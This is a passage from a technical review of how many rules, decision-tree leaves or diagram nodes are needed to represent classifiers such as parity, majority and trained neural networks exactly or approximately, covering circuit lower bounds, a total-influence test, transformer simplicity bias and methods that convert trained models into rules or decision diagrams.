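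Basu, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2018), in *Polynomials that Sign Represent Parity and Descartes' Rule of Signs*, prove the bound of 1.5^n for a weighted vote over terms, a more powerful format in which every term that holds adds its weight and the sign of the total gives the answer. Krause shows how to turn any list into such a vote by giving each rule twice the weight of the next one, positive for one answer and negative for the other, so that the first matching rule outweighs all the later ones together. So letting every matching rule contribute, instead of only the first, would not make parity manageable.

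A more general argument, which also covers majority, turns the list into a circuit. A circuit here is a network of AND and OR gates whose inputs are literals. Its depth is the number of layers, and its size is the number of gates. A DNF has depth 2. Krause writes a rule list as a circuit of depth 3:

- The first layer checks that a rule's condition fails, which is an OR of negated literals.
- The second layer checks, for each rule that answers yes, that its condition holds and all earlier ones fail. This is an AND.
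- The third layer is an OR over the rules that answer yes.

A list of m rules can be written as a depth-3 circuit with at most 2m + 1 gates, so a function that needs a large depth-3 circuit also needs a long list. *Optimal Shallow Circuits for Majority* (Lecomte and Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes lower bounds from 1993 for these circuits, which are 2^(0.618√n) gates for parity and 2^(0.849√n) for majority. *The Exact Complexity of Majority in Depth-Three Circuits with Bottom Fan-in Three* (Gurumukhani, Kleber and colleagues, 2026) gives a tight bound for parity of n^(1/4) × 2^√n, up to a constant factor.

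These bounds are exponential in √n rather than n, so they are weak for rule lists, which need far more rules to compute parity than depth-3 circuits need gates. With 100 features, for example, a circuit can compute the parity of each of ten blocks of ten features, then the parity of the ten results. This takes 10,753 gates if the inner parities and their negations are written as CNFs and the outer parity as a DNF. A rule list for the parity of the same 100 features would need at least 4 × 10^17 rules.

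Until recently, majority seemed to need larger depth-3 circuits than parity. The best known construction for majority had about 2^√(n log n) gates, and researchers had repeatedly conjectured that it was optimal. In September 2026, Lecomte and Ramakrishnan published a construction with 2^(O(√n)) gates, where O(√n) means at most a constant times √n. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the construction, which works for every function that depends only on how many features are true.

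The circuit splits the features into k blocks, with k close to √n, and counts the true features in each block. A test adds a fixed shift to each block's count and checks that the k results all have different remainders when divided by k. With three blocks, the remainders must be 0, 1 and 2 in some order. This fixes the sum of the remainders, so subtracting the shifts gives the remainder of the total count. Two such tests, with different values of k that share no common factor, determine the count exactly. Each test compares only two blocks at a time, which keeps it small. A random test accepts roughly a fraction e^(−k) of the inputs with the right count, so an OR of 2^(O(√n)) tests covers them all.

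A rule list cannot use this trick, because each test is an AND of many ORs and a rule's condition is a single AND of literals. But the trick does mean that the circuit argument cannot prove a bound for majority much better than 2^√n. A stronger bound follows from a theorem in *Shrinkage of Decision Lists and DNF Formulas*. If a function on n features has a list of m rules, it also has a decision tree with at most about 2^(n − cn/log m) leaves, for some constant c. A function with a short list therefore has a tree far smaller than the full one, which has 2^n leaves. But a tree has at least as many leaves as the two classes' smallest DNFs have terms, and for majority that is about 1.6 × 2^n/√n. Together, these bounds imply that a list for majority needs at least 2^(c′n/log n) rules, for another constant c′. Since the theorem does not specify the constant, we cannot calculate the minimum for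 21 features from this bound.

### Conditions that count

All these bounds assume that a condition is an AND of literals. If a condition may be an m-of-n rule, majority takes one rule ("if at least 11 of the 21 hold, yes") and a default. Parity on 20 features takes a list of 21 rules:

1. If at least 20 hold, no.
2. If at least 19 hold, yes.
3. If at least 18 hold, no.
4. Continue down to "if at least 1 holds, yes".
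5. Otherwise, no.

The same pattern works for any function of the number of true inputs and needs at most n + 1 rules, because the first condition to match determines the exact count. Decision diagrams, in which paths can merge, can also represent parity with few nodes.

| Decision | DNF terms, yes | DNF terms, no | Leaves in a tree | Rules in a list | Rules in a list with "at least k" conditions |
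|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 20 features | 524,288 | 524,288 | 1,048,576 | at least 3,326 | at most 21 |
| Majority of 21 features | 352,716 | 352,716 | 705,432 | exact minimum unknown | 2 |
| Any of 20 pairs | 20 | 1,048,576 | at least 1,048,596 | at most 21 | at most 21 |
| Comparing two 20-digit binary numbers | 1,572,863 | 1,048,575 | at least 2,621,438 | at most 41 | at most 41 |

Trees do badly throughout because their leaves have to describe both classes.

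Some decisions need exponentially many rules even when each rule's condition can be any threshold function, with arbitrary weights. Chattopadhyay, Mahajan and colleagues (2019) study lists of such rules in *Lower bounds for linear decision lists*. Suppose two people answer the same n yes/no questions, and a classifier outputs yes if they disagree on more than half of them. With the 2n answers as features, any such list needs at least 2^(0.18n) rules once n is large. For 100 questions, this formula gives about 262,000 rules.

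The proof arranges the decisions in a table, with a row for each possible set of answers from the first person and a column for each possible set from the second. A threshold condition adds a score for the row to a score for the column. Once the rows and columns are sorted by score, the condition either always holds in a large block in one corner or never holds in a large block in the opposite corner. In the first case, the rule gives the whole block one answer. In the second, the rule never applies in the block, so the proof repeats the step there with the next rule. A short list must therefore give a single answer throughout some large block. But any two large groups of people include one pair who mostly agree and another pair who mostly disagree, so no such block exists.

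This example matters more for trained models than parity does, because a small neural network can compute it. For each question, one hidden unit can detect "at least one of the two said yes" and another "both said yes". Subtracting the second total from the first gives the number of disagreements, so 200 hidden units are enough for 100 questions. But a list of threshold rules over the same inputs has hundreds of thousands of entries. Adding a feature for each question that records whether the two disagree would reduce the list to a single m-of-n rule. As with the diagonal boundary, adding the right features shortens the rules more than any change to their format.

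Researchers can prove few results of this kind for more powerful formats. Podolskii and Prior write in *Alternation Depth of Threshold Decision Lists* that threshold lists are a subclass of two-layer threshold circuits, which are the current frontier of explicit lower bounds.

### A comparison with an unusual CNF

Rosenberg, Brubaker and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI using expressive Boolean formulas*, compare the formats on small counting rules. Their own classifier is a formula whose operators include AND, OR, "at least k", "at most k" and "exactly k". They train it with a local search that makes small changes to a formula, and describe its results on public data sets as generally competitive with the other classifiers they tried.

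For "at least 3 of 5", their formula has a complexity of 6, from five literals and one operator. The tree has the 19 tests mentioned earlier, and they report a CNF with 13 clauses and 29 literals in total. The tree's figure counts tests and the CNF's counts literals, so the two are not exactly comparable. Over a range of rules with more features, they rank trees as the least compact and their own formulas as by far the most compact. For "at least 3 of 10", a tree needs 164 tests, while the formula's complexity is 11.

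Rosenberg and colleagues say that the CNF contains 11 literals, but five features and their negations supply only ten. The CNF must therefore contain auxiliary variables, which do not correspond to any feature. That fits the encoding they used, a sequential counter, which adds variables for running totals such as "at least two of the first three features are true".

A CNF over the original features alone needs ten clauses of three literals, one for each choice of three features, because any three of the five must include a true one. Its total length is 30, while the reported CNF, which uses auxiliary variables, has 13 clauses and a total length of 29. Auxiliary variables therefore help very little with five features. With 21 features, a sequential counter for majority uses them to reduce the number of clauses from 352,716 to a few hundred.

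The lower bounds still hold, because they apply to rules over the original features. But a CNF's length can be a poor guide to its readability. To check a case against a CNF with auxiliary variables, a reader has to work out the running totals first, even though the same condition can be written as "at least 11 of 21".

### Which of these functions do trained models resemble?

Classifiers that decide by weighted vote are the clearest examples. Random forests and boosted trees decide by a vote of their trees, and each neuron in the multilayer network that Audemard and colleagues define is a threshold function of its inputs. Even a very small forest can therefore need a very large exact rule set. A forest of 21 trees that each test a single, different feature has 42 leaves and computes majority, but its smallest exact DNF has 352,716 terms.

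These definitions establish only that such models add up votes. They do not tell us how evenly a trained model spreads its weights, and that makes a huge difference to the number of rules. Take this threshold function:

8A + 4B + 2C + D ≥ 6

Each weight is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so a list with one literal per rule can decide the vote: if A, yes; if NOT B, no; if NOT C, no; otherwise, yes. When weights keep halving like this, n features never need more than n rules and a default. Equal weights give a majority vote. A trained model probably falls in between, and we can't tell where from its architecture alone. In a real forest, each tree also tests several features, and many features appear in more than one tree, so the vote is not a plain count of features.

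A model is much less likely to learn parity over many features from ordinary data. Changing any one feature would have to reverse the decision, whatever the values of the others, so a higher income would count for or against a loan depending on the exact values of all the other features. This is a plausibility argument, not a measurement. There are exceptions, such as a classifier that checks a data packet's parity bit.

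Parity over two features is common, however. One example is a mismatch between the billing country and the delivery country, where each feature records whether the country is domestic. A model that counts such mismatches computes the same kind of function as the questionnaire classifier, so an exact rule set over the raw features also needs too many rules to write down.

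## How much shorter can the rules be if some errors are allowed?

Allowing a few errors can greatly reduce the number of rules. The exact DNF for comparing two 20-digit binary numbers, x and y, has 1,572,863 terms, while a DNF that compares only the first six digits has 95. The shorter DNF is wrong only when those six digits match and x is smaller than y, which happens for about 0.8% of inputs.

The short DNF is therefore an ε-approximation with ε = 0.008. But an error rate means little without a baseline. If a model answers yes to half of all inputs, an empty rule set, which always answers no, has an error of 50%, so a rule set with an error of 25% only halves the baseline error.

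### Parity

Parity is much harder to shorten. Blais and Tan prove that 2^((1−2ε)n) terms of (1−2ε)n literals can approximate parity on n features with error ε. For 20 features and 25% error, the approximation uses 1,024 terms of ten literals, while exact parity needs 524,288 terms of twenty.

The rules for 25% error split the features into two halves of ten and output yes if either half has an even number of true features. When the total number of true features is odd, exactly one half is even, so the rules correctly output yes. When the total is even, the halves are either both odd, and the rules correctly output no, or both even, and they wrongly output yes. These two cases are equally common, so the rules misclassify half of the inputs with an even total, which is a quarter of all inputs. Checking each half takes 512 terms.

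Any term that leaves out a feature covers as many even inputs as odd ones, but the terms overlap only on even inputs. Each odd input satisfies exactly one of the 1,024 terms, while each wrongly accepted even input satisfies two. Together, the terms therefore cover all 524,288 odd inputs but only 262,144 even ones.

A second split reduces the error. If the features are divided into four blocks of five, A to D, the first split separates AB from CD and the second separates AC from BD. The rules output yes if each split has at least one even half. An input with an odd total always meets this condition, and one with an even total meets it only a quarter of the time, so the error is 12.5%. Each term now has to fix the values of the features in three of the four blocks, which gives 32,768 terms of 15 literals. The formula gives 65,536 terms for 10% error, but that figure is a rough guide because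 the construction works as described only for errors of 25%, 12.5%, 6.25% and so on.

Blais and Tan also show that no DNF with the same error can have a smaller width. Their lower bound on the number of terms is less tight. It is within a factor of about 4n of the number in their construction when n is large, but for 20 features and 25% error it is only 26 terms.

### Majority and other monotone functions

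The rules for a majority vote of n inputs can be shortened far more. O'Donnell and Wimmer (2007) prove in *Approximation by DNF* that 2^(O(√n)) terms are enough for any constant error below 50%, and that only the constant in the exponent could be improved.

Randomly built terms can approximate a majority vote with far fewer terms than an exact DNF needs. Suppose the vote is over 101 features, and we build each term from 20 random picks, repeats allowed, requiring every picked feature to be true. An input with 60 true features is about 38 times as likely to satisfy such a term as one with 50. With about 727,000 terms, inputs well above the halfway mark nearly always satisfy at least one, and inputs well below it rarely satisfy any. These rules are wrong on about 17% of inputs on average, mostly those near a tie. An exact DNF needs about 2 × 10^29 terms. However, 727,000 terms are still too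 many for a person to read, and 710 terms with ten picks each are wrong on about 27% of inputs.

No monotone function needs more terms than majority for exact rules, but some need far more when errors are allowed. O'Donnell and Wimmer construct one for which any DNF or CNF with 1% error needs at least 2^(cn/log n) terms, for some constant c.

Negations never shorten exact rules for a monotone model, but Blais, Håstad and colleagues (2013) found in *On DNF approximators for monotone Boolean functions* that they can shorten approximate ones. For one monotone function and error rate, a DNF with negations needs a number of terms proportional to n, while one without them needs at least on the order of n². So the shortest approximation of a loan model in which a higher income always helps might contain a rule that requires a low income, and a reader could easily mistake that requirement for something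 the model does.

### Every other function

Blais and Tan prove that every function has an ε-approximation with O(2^n/log n) terms, where the constant depends on ε. Their algorithm relabels a small random share of the negative inputs as positive. This makes some large subcubes that contained a few negative inputs entirely positive, and the algorithm randomly selects some of these subcubes as terms. As in the parity construction, the terms overlap heavily on the misclassified inputs and much less on the correctly classified ones.

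The theorem matters only for enormous n. With 100 features and 10% error, it allows more than 2^99 terms, but 2^99 is already enough for an exact DNF. A companion theorem on width guarantees terms with slightly fewer than n literals, but with 1,000 features and 10% error the reduction is only eight.

Almost every function needs on the order of 2^n/n terms even when some errors are allowed. For 20 features and 25% error, Blais and Tan's bound is about 6,000 terms for the average function. Parity, the hardest function to write exactly, needs at most 1,024 terms, so it is easier to approximate than a typical function.

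### Pruning a rule list

Someone who already has a long rule list can often delete most of it. *Decision list compression by mild random restrictions* (Lovett, Wu and Zhang, 2019) first deletes the rules with long conditions. In a list of m rules, deleting every rule with more than log2(m/ε) literals causes an error of at most ε. For 1,000 rules and 1% error, this removes all rules with 17 or more literals. Each applies to at most one input in 131,072, so together they decide less than 0.8% of inputs.

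Their main theorem is that if no rule in a list has more than w literals, then (2 + (1/w) log(1/ε))^(O(w)) of the rules are enough to keep the error within ε, however many there were originally. The rules to keep are those that decide the most inputs. In the list for comparing two 20-digit numbers, each pair of rules decides half of the remaining inputs, so the first twelve rules and the default have the same 0.8% error as the 95-term DNF. The exact list has 41 rules.

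### A test for trained models

Parity and majority are known functions, so we can look for a clever way to construct a short approximation. We usually don't know whether a trained model has one, and a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. But we can rule out some short approximations by querying the model.

The test uses total influence, also known as average sensitivity. This is the expected number of features whose single flip changes the decision, over random inputs. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, write it as a sum over the features:

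I(f) = Σ_i Pr( f(x) ≠ f(x with feature i flipped) )

For parity, flipping any feature changes the decision, so I(f) = n. For a majority of 21 features, flipping one changes the decision only if the other 20 are evenly split, so I(f) is about 3.7.

A DNF with short terms has low total influence I. If a DNF of width w accepts an input, some term in it is true for that input. Flipping a feature outside that term leaves the term true, so at most w single-feature flips can turn the yes into a no. Each of these flips, done in reverse, turns a no into a yes. Counting both directions gives I ≤ 2 × P(yes) × w, which is at most w if the DNF accepts no more than half of all inputs. Blais and Tan cite a theorem of Amano that I ≤ w for every DNF of width w.

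Errors can change total influence only by a limited amount. If we change the answer on one input, this affects at most the n flips that start there and the n flips that end there. Changing the answers on a fraction ε of inputs therefore shifts total influence by at most 2εn. So if a DNF of width w approximates f with error ε, then

w ≥ I(f) − 2εn

For parity the right-hand side is (1 − 2ε)n, which is exactly the width of Blais and Tan's rules.

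Estimating I(f) requires no access to the model's internals:

1. Draw a random input in which each feature is true with probability one half.
2. Flip one feature, chosen at random.
3. Query the model on both versions and record whether the decision changed.
4. Repeat this many times and multiply the share of changes, p, by n.

With 10,000 pairs, the estimate is usually within 1% of n. Dividing the inequality by n gives w/n ≥ p − 2ε, so the test is informative only if p, the fraction of random flips that change the decision, is more than twice the allowed error rate ε. For example, if a model has 100 features and 30% of random flips change its decision, any DNF with 5% error needs a term of at least 20 literals. If only 8% of flips change the decision, the test gives no information at 5% error.

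For models that rarely answer yes, the first inequality gives a stronger test:

w ≥ (I(f) − 2εn) / (2(P(yes) + ε))

If a model has 20 features, flags 5% of inputs and has a total influence of 1, rules that approximate it with 1% error need a width of at least 5. The general test shows only that the width must be at least 1.

Both classes of a model have the same total influence, so the general test also applies to CNFs. It applies to the depth of decision trees too, because a tree of depth k gives a DNF of width k. Rule lists may need only half the width. When flipping a feature changes a rule list's decision, a different rule decides afterwards, and the flipped feature must appear in whichever of the two rules comes first in the list. Counting as before then gives I ≤ 2w.

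Random inputs can include impossible combinations of features, on which the model cannot be queried. For example, no applicant can have an income above 60,000 but not above 40,000.

A low result does not mean that short rules exist. For an exact majority of 21 features, the test requires only four literals, but the true width is 11. O'Donnell and Wimmer's hard monotone function has a total influence of only O(log n). Low total influence does limit the number of features an approximation needs. Friedgut proved in 1998 that if I(f) is at most M, then 2^(O(M/ε)) features are enough for an error of ε (quoted in Keller and Lifshitz, 2018, *Approximation of Biased Boolean Functions of Small Total Influence by DNF's*). With M = 3 and ε = 10%, that is about a billion features even if the hidden constant is 1, so the guarantee is useless for most models.

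Keller and Lifshitz study functions that rarely output yes, and they measure the error ε as a fraction of the yes outputs. If a function's total influence is close to the minimum possible for its share of yes outputs, the number of terms needed does not grow with the number of variables, n. But their bound is doubly exponential in M/ε, where M measures how far total influence exceeds that minimum, and they show that doubly exponential growth is unavoidable.

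### Do trained networks have low total influence?

Most of the recent evidence concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and much of it points to low total influence. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on tasks with up to 256 inputs. The networks learned the majority function, and some also computed it correctly on inputs eight times longer than any in training. They failed to fit even the training examples for parity.

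Altabaa and colleagues also checked how well average sensitivity predicts which tasks a transformer can learn. The prediction was correct for six of the nine tasks it applies to. In the other three, sensitivity was low but the transformers failed to learn the task, so low sensitivity is not enough to make a task learnable.

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, trace part of the bias to the random initial weights. They prove that for long enough inputs, a random transformer almost surely has some inputs for which flipping any single bit leaves the answer unchanged. Parity has no such inputs. A random Boolean function has at least one with a probability of only about 63%, so the bias doesn't come merely from most functions having them. In their experiments, the bias persisted after training.

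But the same theorem excludes the function that copies the first input bit, which is a rule with a single literal. Transformers easily learn that function at moderate lengths, so the theorem is about extremely long inputs. The functions it excludes are not the same as those that are hard to write as rules.

Other networks may behave differently. Peters and colleagues describe transformers as more biased toward simple functions than LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes its input step by step. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with plain multilayer networks on parities over half of the input bits. The plain networks kept improving on large parities as the data grew, while the transformers struggled. However, the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference. A theoretical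 result also points in the other direction. *Annealed correlation and quenched noise sensitivity in biased deep neural networks* (2026) proves that deep binary networks with random weights and biases are sensitive to small input noise over a wide range of depths, although these networks are untrained.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) measured the influence of each of 256 tokens (pieces of text) on the output of three real language models, GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B. Only five to ten tokens had at least a tenth of the total influence each, so together they held at least half of it. An approximation might therefore ignore most of the text, but an exact rule set could not, because every token had some influence. The paper's measure of influence is based on derivatives rather than flips, so its numbers cannot be used directly in the width test.

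The preference for simple functions can also produce a wrong model. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on inputs with some bits randomly flipped. On random functions of a few features, the transformers reached nearly the best possible accuracy on the noisy data but typically failed to learn the original function, especially when a less sensitive function fitted the noisy data better. Short rules could match such a model perfectly and still not compute the original function.

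Parity over many features would require long rules, but it is probably rare in trained transformers. Altabaa and colleagues' transformers did learn parity over a few features, but this requires few terms, only eight for four features. Majority is a bigger obstacle to short rules. Transformers learn it easily and it passes the total-influence test, yet even its approximations need a number of terms exponential in √n.

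### When some inputs are more common than others

All these theorems, and the test, give every combination of features equal weight, which can be misleading. If all combinations of the 40 features in the fraud filter with 20 pairs are equally likely, at least one pair is complete in 99.7% of cases, so "flag everything" has an error of only 0.3%. Now suppose each feature is true in 5% of real transactions, independently of the others. The filter then flags about 5% of transactions, so "flag everything" is wrong on the other 95%. "Flag nothing" is wrong on only about 5%, but it misses every transaction the filter was built to catch.

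Approximation can be much easier when most real inputs fall on a small number of feature combinations. If 500 combinations account for 95% of real inputs, then 500 full-length terms are enough to reproduce 95% of the decisions, even for parity. However, a low error rate over all possible combinations doesn't guarantee accuracy on real inputs. With 20 features, an error rate of 1% allows 10,485 wrong combinations, which could include every combination that occurs in practice.

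One step of the test applies to any single input, however rare. If flipping any one of eleven features changes an input's classification from yes to no, then every term that covers this input in an exact DNF must contain all eleven features. One such input from real data is enough to show that an exact DNF needs a width of at least 11. This argument does not apply to approximations, because they may get that input wrong.

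### Errors in only one direction

A bank might accept rules that reject some applicants the model would approve, but not rules that approve applicants the model would reject. Blais and colleagues call a rule set a lower approximator if it outputs yes only where the model does, and an upper approximator if it outputs yes everywhere the model does. Deleting terms from an exact DNF gives a lower approximator, and deleting literals from its terms gives an upper one.

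The number of terms needed can depend heavily on which kind of error is allowed. Blais and Tan's rules for parity are an upper approximator, since they accept every odd input. A lower approximator may not accept any even input, so each of its terms covers a single input, as in exact parity. With an error of 25%, it needs 262,144 terms, while the upper approximator has 1,024.

For majority, a lower approximator, meaning a rule set that never accepts a negative input, can't be much shorter than exact rules. Blais and colleagues prove that it needs 2^(n−O(√n log n)) terms at 10% error, whereas 2^(O(√n)) terms are enough if the rules may also accept some negative inputs. With 101 features, each term of a lower approximator must require at least 51 features to be true. About 45% of the positive inputs have 51, 52 or 53 true features. That is about 5.7 × 10^29 inputs, and one term covers at most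 1,276 of them. Even at 17% error, the rules must cover about a quarter of these inputs, which takes more than 10^26 terms. The 727,000 random terms reach the same error because they may also accept some inputs just below the majority threshold.

Every monotone function has a lower approximator with 2^(n−Ω(√n)) terms, so some shortening is always possible. When a lower and an upper approximator are both short enough to use, they work well together. If they agree on an input, their answer must match the model's, and the fraction of inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates.

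## Which trained models have been converted exactly, and what can be asked of the result?

Researchers have converted several kinds of trained model exactly, although most of these models were small. The result is often a decision diagram, a graph of yes/no tests in which paths can merge, rather than a rule set.

### From a neuron to a diagram

Shi, Shih and colleagues (2020), in *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks*, convert networks whose inputs are binary features and whose neurons are threshold functions. Their example neuron has three inputs and outputs 1 when

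1.15A + 0.95B − 1.05C ≥ 0.52

If C is false, A or B alone is enough. If C is true, the neuron needs both. The simpler neuron A + B − C ≥ 1 makes the same decisions, which amount to "at least two of A, B and NOT C". To build its diagram, we test the features in a fixed order and keep a running total:

1. Test A. The total is now 0 or 1.
2. Test B. The total is now 0, 1 or 2.
3. If the total is 0, answer no. If it is 2, answer yes. C cannot change either result.
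4. If the total is 1, test C and answer yes only if C is false.

A total of 1 can come from A or from B. A decision tree needs a separate test of C for each case, for five tests in all. Only the total matters from there on, so the diagram sends both paths to the same node and needs four tests.

The saving grows quickly with the number of features. There are 2^i ways to set the first i features, but if the weights are small integers, these produce only a few different totals. With integer weights, the diagram for n features has O(nW) nodes, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the threshold. For arbitrary real weights, the bound is O(2^(n/2)) nodes, and the conversion is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast in every case as n grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

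Trained weights are rarely integers, so the fast method first rounds them to a fixed number of digits. The diagram then matches the rounded neuron, which may differ from the original. Shi and colleagues tested this on single neurons with 256 inputs, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Accuracy was about 97.8% with one digit and 98.6% with two. But each extra digit makes W about ten times larger, and with five digits all ten attempts ran out of memory.

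### From neurons to a network

A diagram can also be written as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Connecting the neurons' circuits in the same way as the neurons themselves gives a circuit for the whole network. This circuit is exact but hard to analyse, so Shi and colleagues compile it into a sentential decision diagram (SDD), a more general kind of diagram in which a node can branch on a formula over several features. They work from the inputs to the output, building each gate's SDD from the SDDs of the gates that feed it.

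In an SDD, the parts of an AND share no features, and no two parts of an OR can be true at once. Counting the accepted inputs is therefore simple arithmetic: multiply at each AND and add at each OR. The three-input neuron, for example, can be written as

(NOT C AND (A OR B)) OR (C AND A AND B)

The first part accepts three inputs and the second accepts one, so the neuron accepts four of the eight. Adding up the inputs covered by each term of its DNF wrongly gives six. The terms A AND B, A AND NOT C, and B AND NOT C cover two inputs each, but all three cover the input where A and B are true and C is false, so that input is counted three times.

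Combining two SDDs takes time at most proportional to the product of their sizes. One combination is manageable, but a long series can still produce an enormous diagram.

### What compilation revealed about digit classifiers

Shi and colleagues applied this to small convolutional networks, which slide the same filter over different parts of an image. The images were 16-by-16-pixel black-and-white handwritten digits. They trained the networks with smooth activations and then replaced these with hard thresholds, so the model they converted is the thresholded network. They used an older, exact neuron compiler here, without rounding.

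A network that separated zeros from ones had 98.74% accuracy, and its SDD had 5,900 nodes. That SDD gives the network's decision on all 2^256 (about 10^77) possible images.

For one image of a zero, the SDD showed that three white pixels guarantee the classification "zero" whatever the other 253 pixels are. A term with only three literals is easy to read, and this one exposed a flaw in the network. When the researchers kept those three pixels white and filled in the rest to look like a one, the network still classified the image as a zero. The SDD also showed that some pixels never affect the decision. Many of these are at the edges, where no filter reaches, but one block nearer the middle feeds only a single filter, whose output has no effect on the decision.

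Shi and colleagues then trained two networks to separate ones from twos, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Their accuracies were 98.18% and 96.93%. To compare their robustness, the researchers calculated how many pixels one has to flip to change the decision:

1. Take the set of all images in one class.
2. Remove every image that a single flip would take out of the set. The remaining images need at least two flips.
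3. Repeat the removal to find those that need at least three flips, and so on, counting the images in each set.

Over all possible images, the more accurate network needed an average of 11.77 flips and the other needed 3.62. Nearly all of these images look like random noise, so the averages are a poor guide to how the networks behave on digits. On the test images, the gap was smaller, at 4.47 flips against 2.61, but still much larger than one would guess from the accuracies. The less robust network also had the smaller SDD, with 203 nodes against 1,298, so a compact representation does not indicate a good model.

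### Why majority has a small diagram

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple diagram for "at least k of n". Each node represents the number of true and false features read so far. The answer is yes after k true features and no after n − k + 1 false ones, so the diagram has k(n − k + 1) nodes. For a majority of 21 features, this gives 11 × 11 = 121 nodes, while the smallest DNF has 352,716 terms. Parity of 20 features needs only 39 nodes, one for the first feature and two for each of the others, because the nodes only have to distinguish odd counts from even ones.

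But the diagram no longer gives the reader a list of rules. Every path to "yes" still corresponds to a term, and the 121 nodes form 352,716 such paths. A reader can easily trace one input, which takes at most 21 tests, but can't read off all the conditions for a yes. For majority, labels such as "six true, four false" would make the nodes understandable, but a node in the diagram of a trained network usually has no such short description.

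The size of a diagram can also depend heavily on the order of the tests. The fraud filter with 20 pairs of features needs 40 nodes if the order keeps each pair together. If the first features of all the pairs come before all the second ones, it needs more than a million, because each of the 2^20 settings of the first features leaves a different set of second features to check. Finding the best order is NP-hard.

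Zhang and colleagues use their construction to convert binarized networks. The weights in these networks are +1 or −1, so each hidden neuron computes "at least k of n literals", and their tool combines the neurons' diagrams layer by layer. It handled networks with up to 784 inputs and 200 hidden neurons. An earlier tool, which learned the diagram by querying the network, was limited to about 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. Even 200 hidden neurons is tiny by current standards, and the new tool builds its diagram only for a chosen region, such as all images that differ from a given one in at most r pixels. The diagram is exact within that region and doesn't apply outside it.

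### Rule lists from very small networks

*NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) extracts rules from networks of ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once we know which neurons are above zero, the rest of the calculation is linear. The method therefore looks for combinations of feature values that determine whether a first-layer neuron is above zero, whatever the other features are. It then combines these into conditions for the next layer's neurons, and continues layer by layer to the output. In the paper's toy example, a network that judges whether tomatoes are ripe by colour and size reduces to two rules, which classify a tomato as ripe if it is red and medium or red and big.

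The networks used to test the method had two hidden layers, with six and three neurons. Their inputs were categories, with numeric features divided into three ranges. The table shows the number of rules for a positive decision, and how fidelity on test data changed when rules that matched no training example were removed.

| Data set | Possible inputs | Rules in the exact list | Rules kept | Fidelity of the kept rules | Fidelity where the network is wrong |
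|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Car acceptability | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

Converting the network with nine hidden neurons produced 12,802 rules on the income data, while memorising every positive combination in the training data would have taken only 1,793. The method inflates the count because each rule has to fix features in order from the first, without skipping any, so a condition on the last feature alone becomes many rules. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this fragmentation, and the shortest exact list could be far smaller.

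With only 108,864 possible inputs, a computer could get an exact rule set more easily by running the network on every one and simplifying the resulting truth table. These experiments therefore don't show that the method works where it would be most useful, on networks with too many possible inputs to list.

The last column shows why rules should be pruned carefully. On the car data, the researchers removed only 19 rules, none of which matched a training example, but the remaining rules agreed with the network on just over half of the test cases it got wrong. An auditor would most want to understand these cases, although there were few of them because the network was right on 96.2% of the test data.

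### One tree for a whole forest

A forest combines the votes of many trees, so a reader cannot follow a single path to see why it gave an answer. In *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020) replace the forest with the smallest single tree that gives the same answer on every possible input, including inputs with numeric features.

This is possible because a forest uses a limited number of cut-offs, which divide the inputs into cells. Each tree's output is constant within a cell, so the vote is too. The algorithm finds the shallowest tree for each box-shaped region of cells. If all the cells in a region have the same class, the tree needs no tests. Otherwise the algorithm tries each cut and picks the one that minimizes the greater of the depths needed on its two sides.

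Ten features with nine cut-offs each give 10^10 cells and about 2.5 × 10^17 regions. Two facts let the algorithm skip many of these regions. First, a region never needs a deeper tree than any region that contains it. Second, if the left side of a cut needs a tree at least as deep as the right side does, moving the cut further right cannot make the overall tree shallower.

Vidal and colleagues prove that finding the smallest single tree equivalent to a forest is NP-hard, and that this tree's depth is at most the sum of the depths of the forest's trees. The forest of 21 one-test trees that computes majority reaches this limit, because a single tree for it needs depth 21. They say such extreme cases are usually artificial, and they found provably smallest trees for forests trained on various practical data sets.

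### Networks designed to be converted

Another option is to restrict the network before training so that it is easy to convert afterwards. Benamira, Guérand and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables*, build networks from blocks with at most nine binary inputs and one binary output. Each block's truth table therefore has at most 512 rows, however complicated the calculation inside the block, and the Quine–McCluskey algorithm turns the table into a short DNF. The network applies each block at several positions along the list of features, and each position gives one rule. A final layer adds the weights of the rules that hold and decides by the sign of the total.

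Some rules can be shortened using common sense. One of the paper's examples requires a person to be born in the UK, not born in the US, not married and not to have gone to university. Nobody is born in both countries, so dropping the US condition doesn't change the decision for any real person.

This approach, TT-rules, handled by far the most features. On a gene activity data set with 23,689 features, it produced 9,472 rules and had 83.5% accuracy, against 83.3% for a linear model. However, the result is a weighted vote over thousands of DNFs, and writing that vote as a single DNF could take as many terms as the majority function needs. TT-rules avoids this by keeping the vote, so a reader has to add up the weights to understand a positive classification.

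The shortest version of the rules does not quite match the network either, because Benamira and colleagues merge blocks whose truth tables are nearly identical or nearly opposite. On the Adult income data, their simplifications reduced accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%. Starting from a network may also be unnecessary. A larger TT-rules model had 85.1% accuracy on the same data with 288 rules, while a rule-based model trained directly on the data had 85.2% with 16.

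*TT-Sparse* (2026) applies the same kind of conversion to a newer network and tests it on 28 data sets. Most blocks learned functions much simpler than their size allows. Simplifying the rules with the training data taken into account made them about half as complex. If such a simplification ignores input combinations that are possible but absent from the data, the rules may differ from the network on new inputs.

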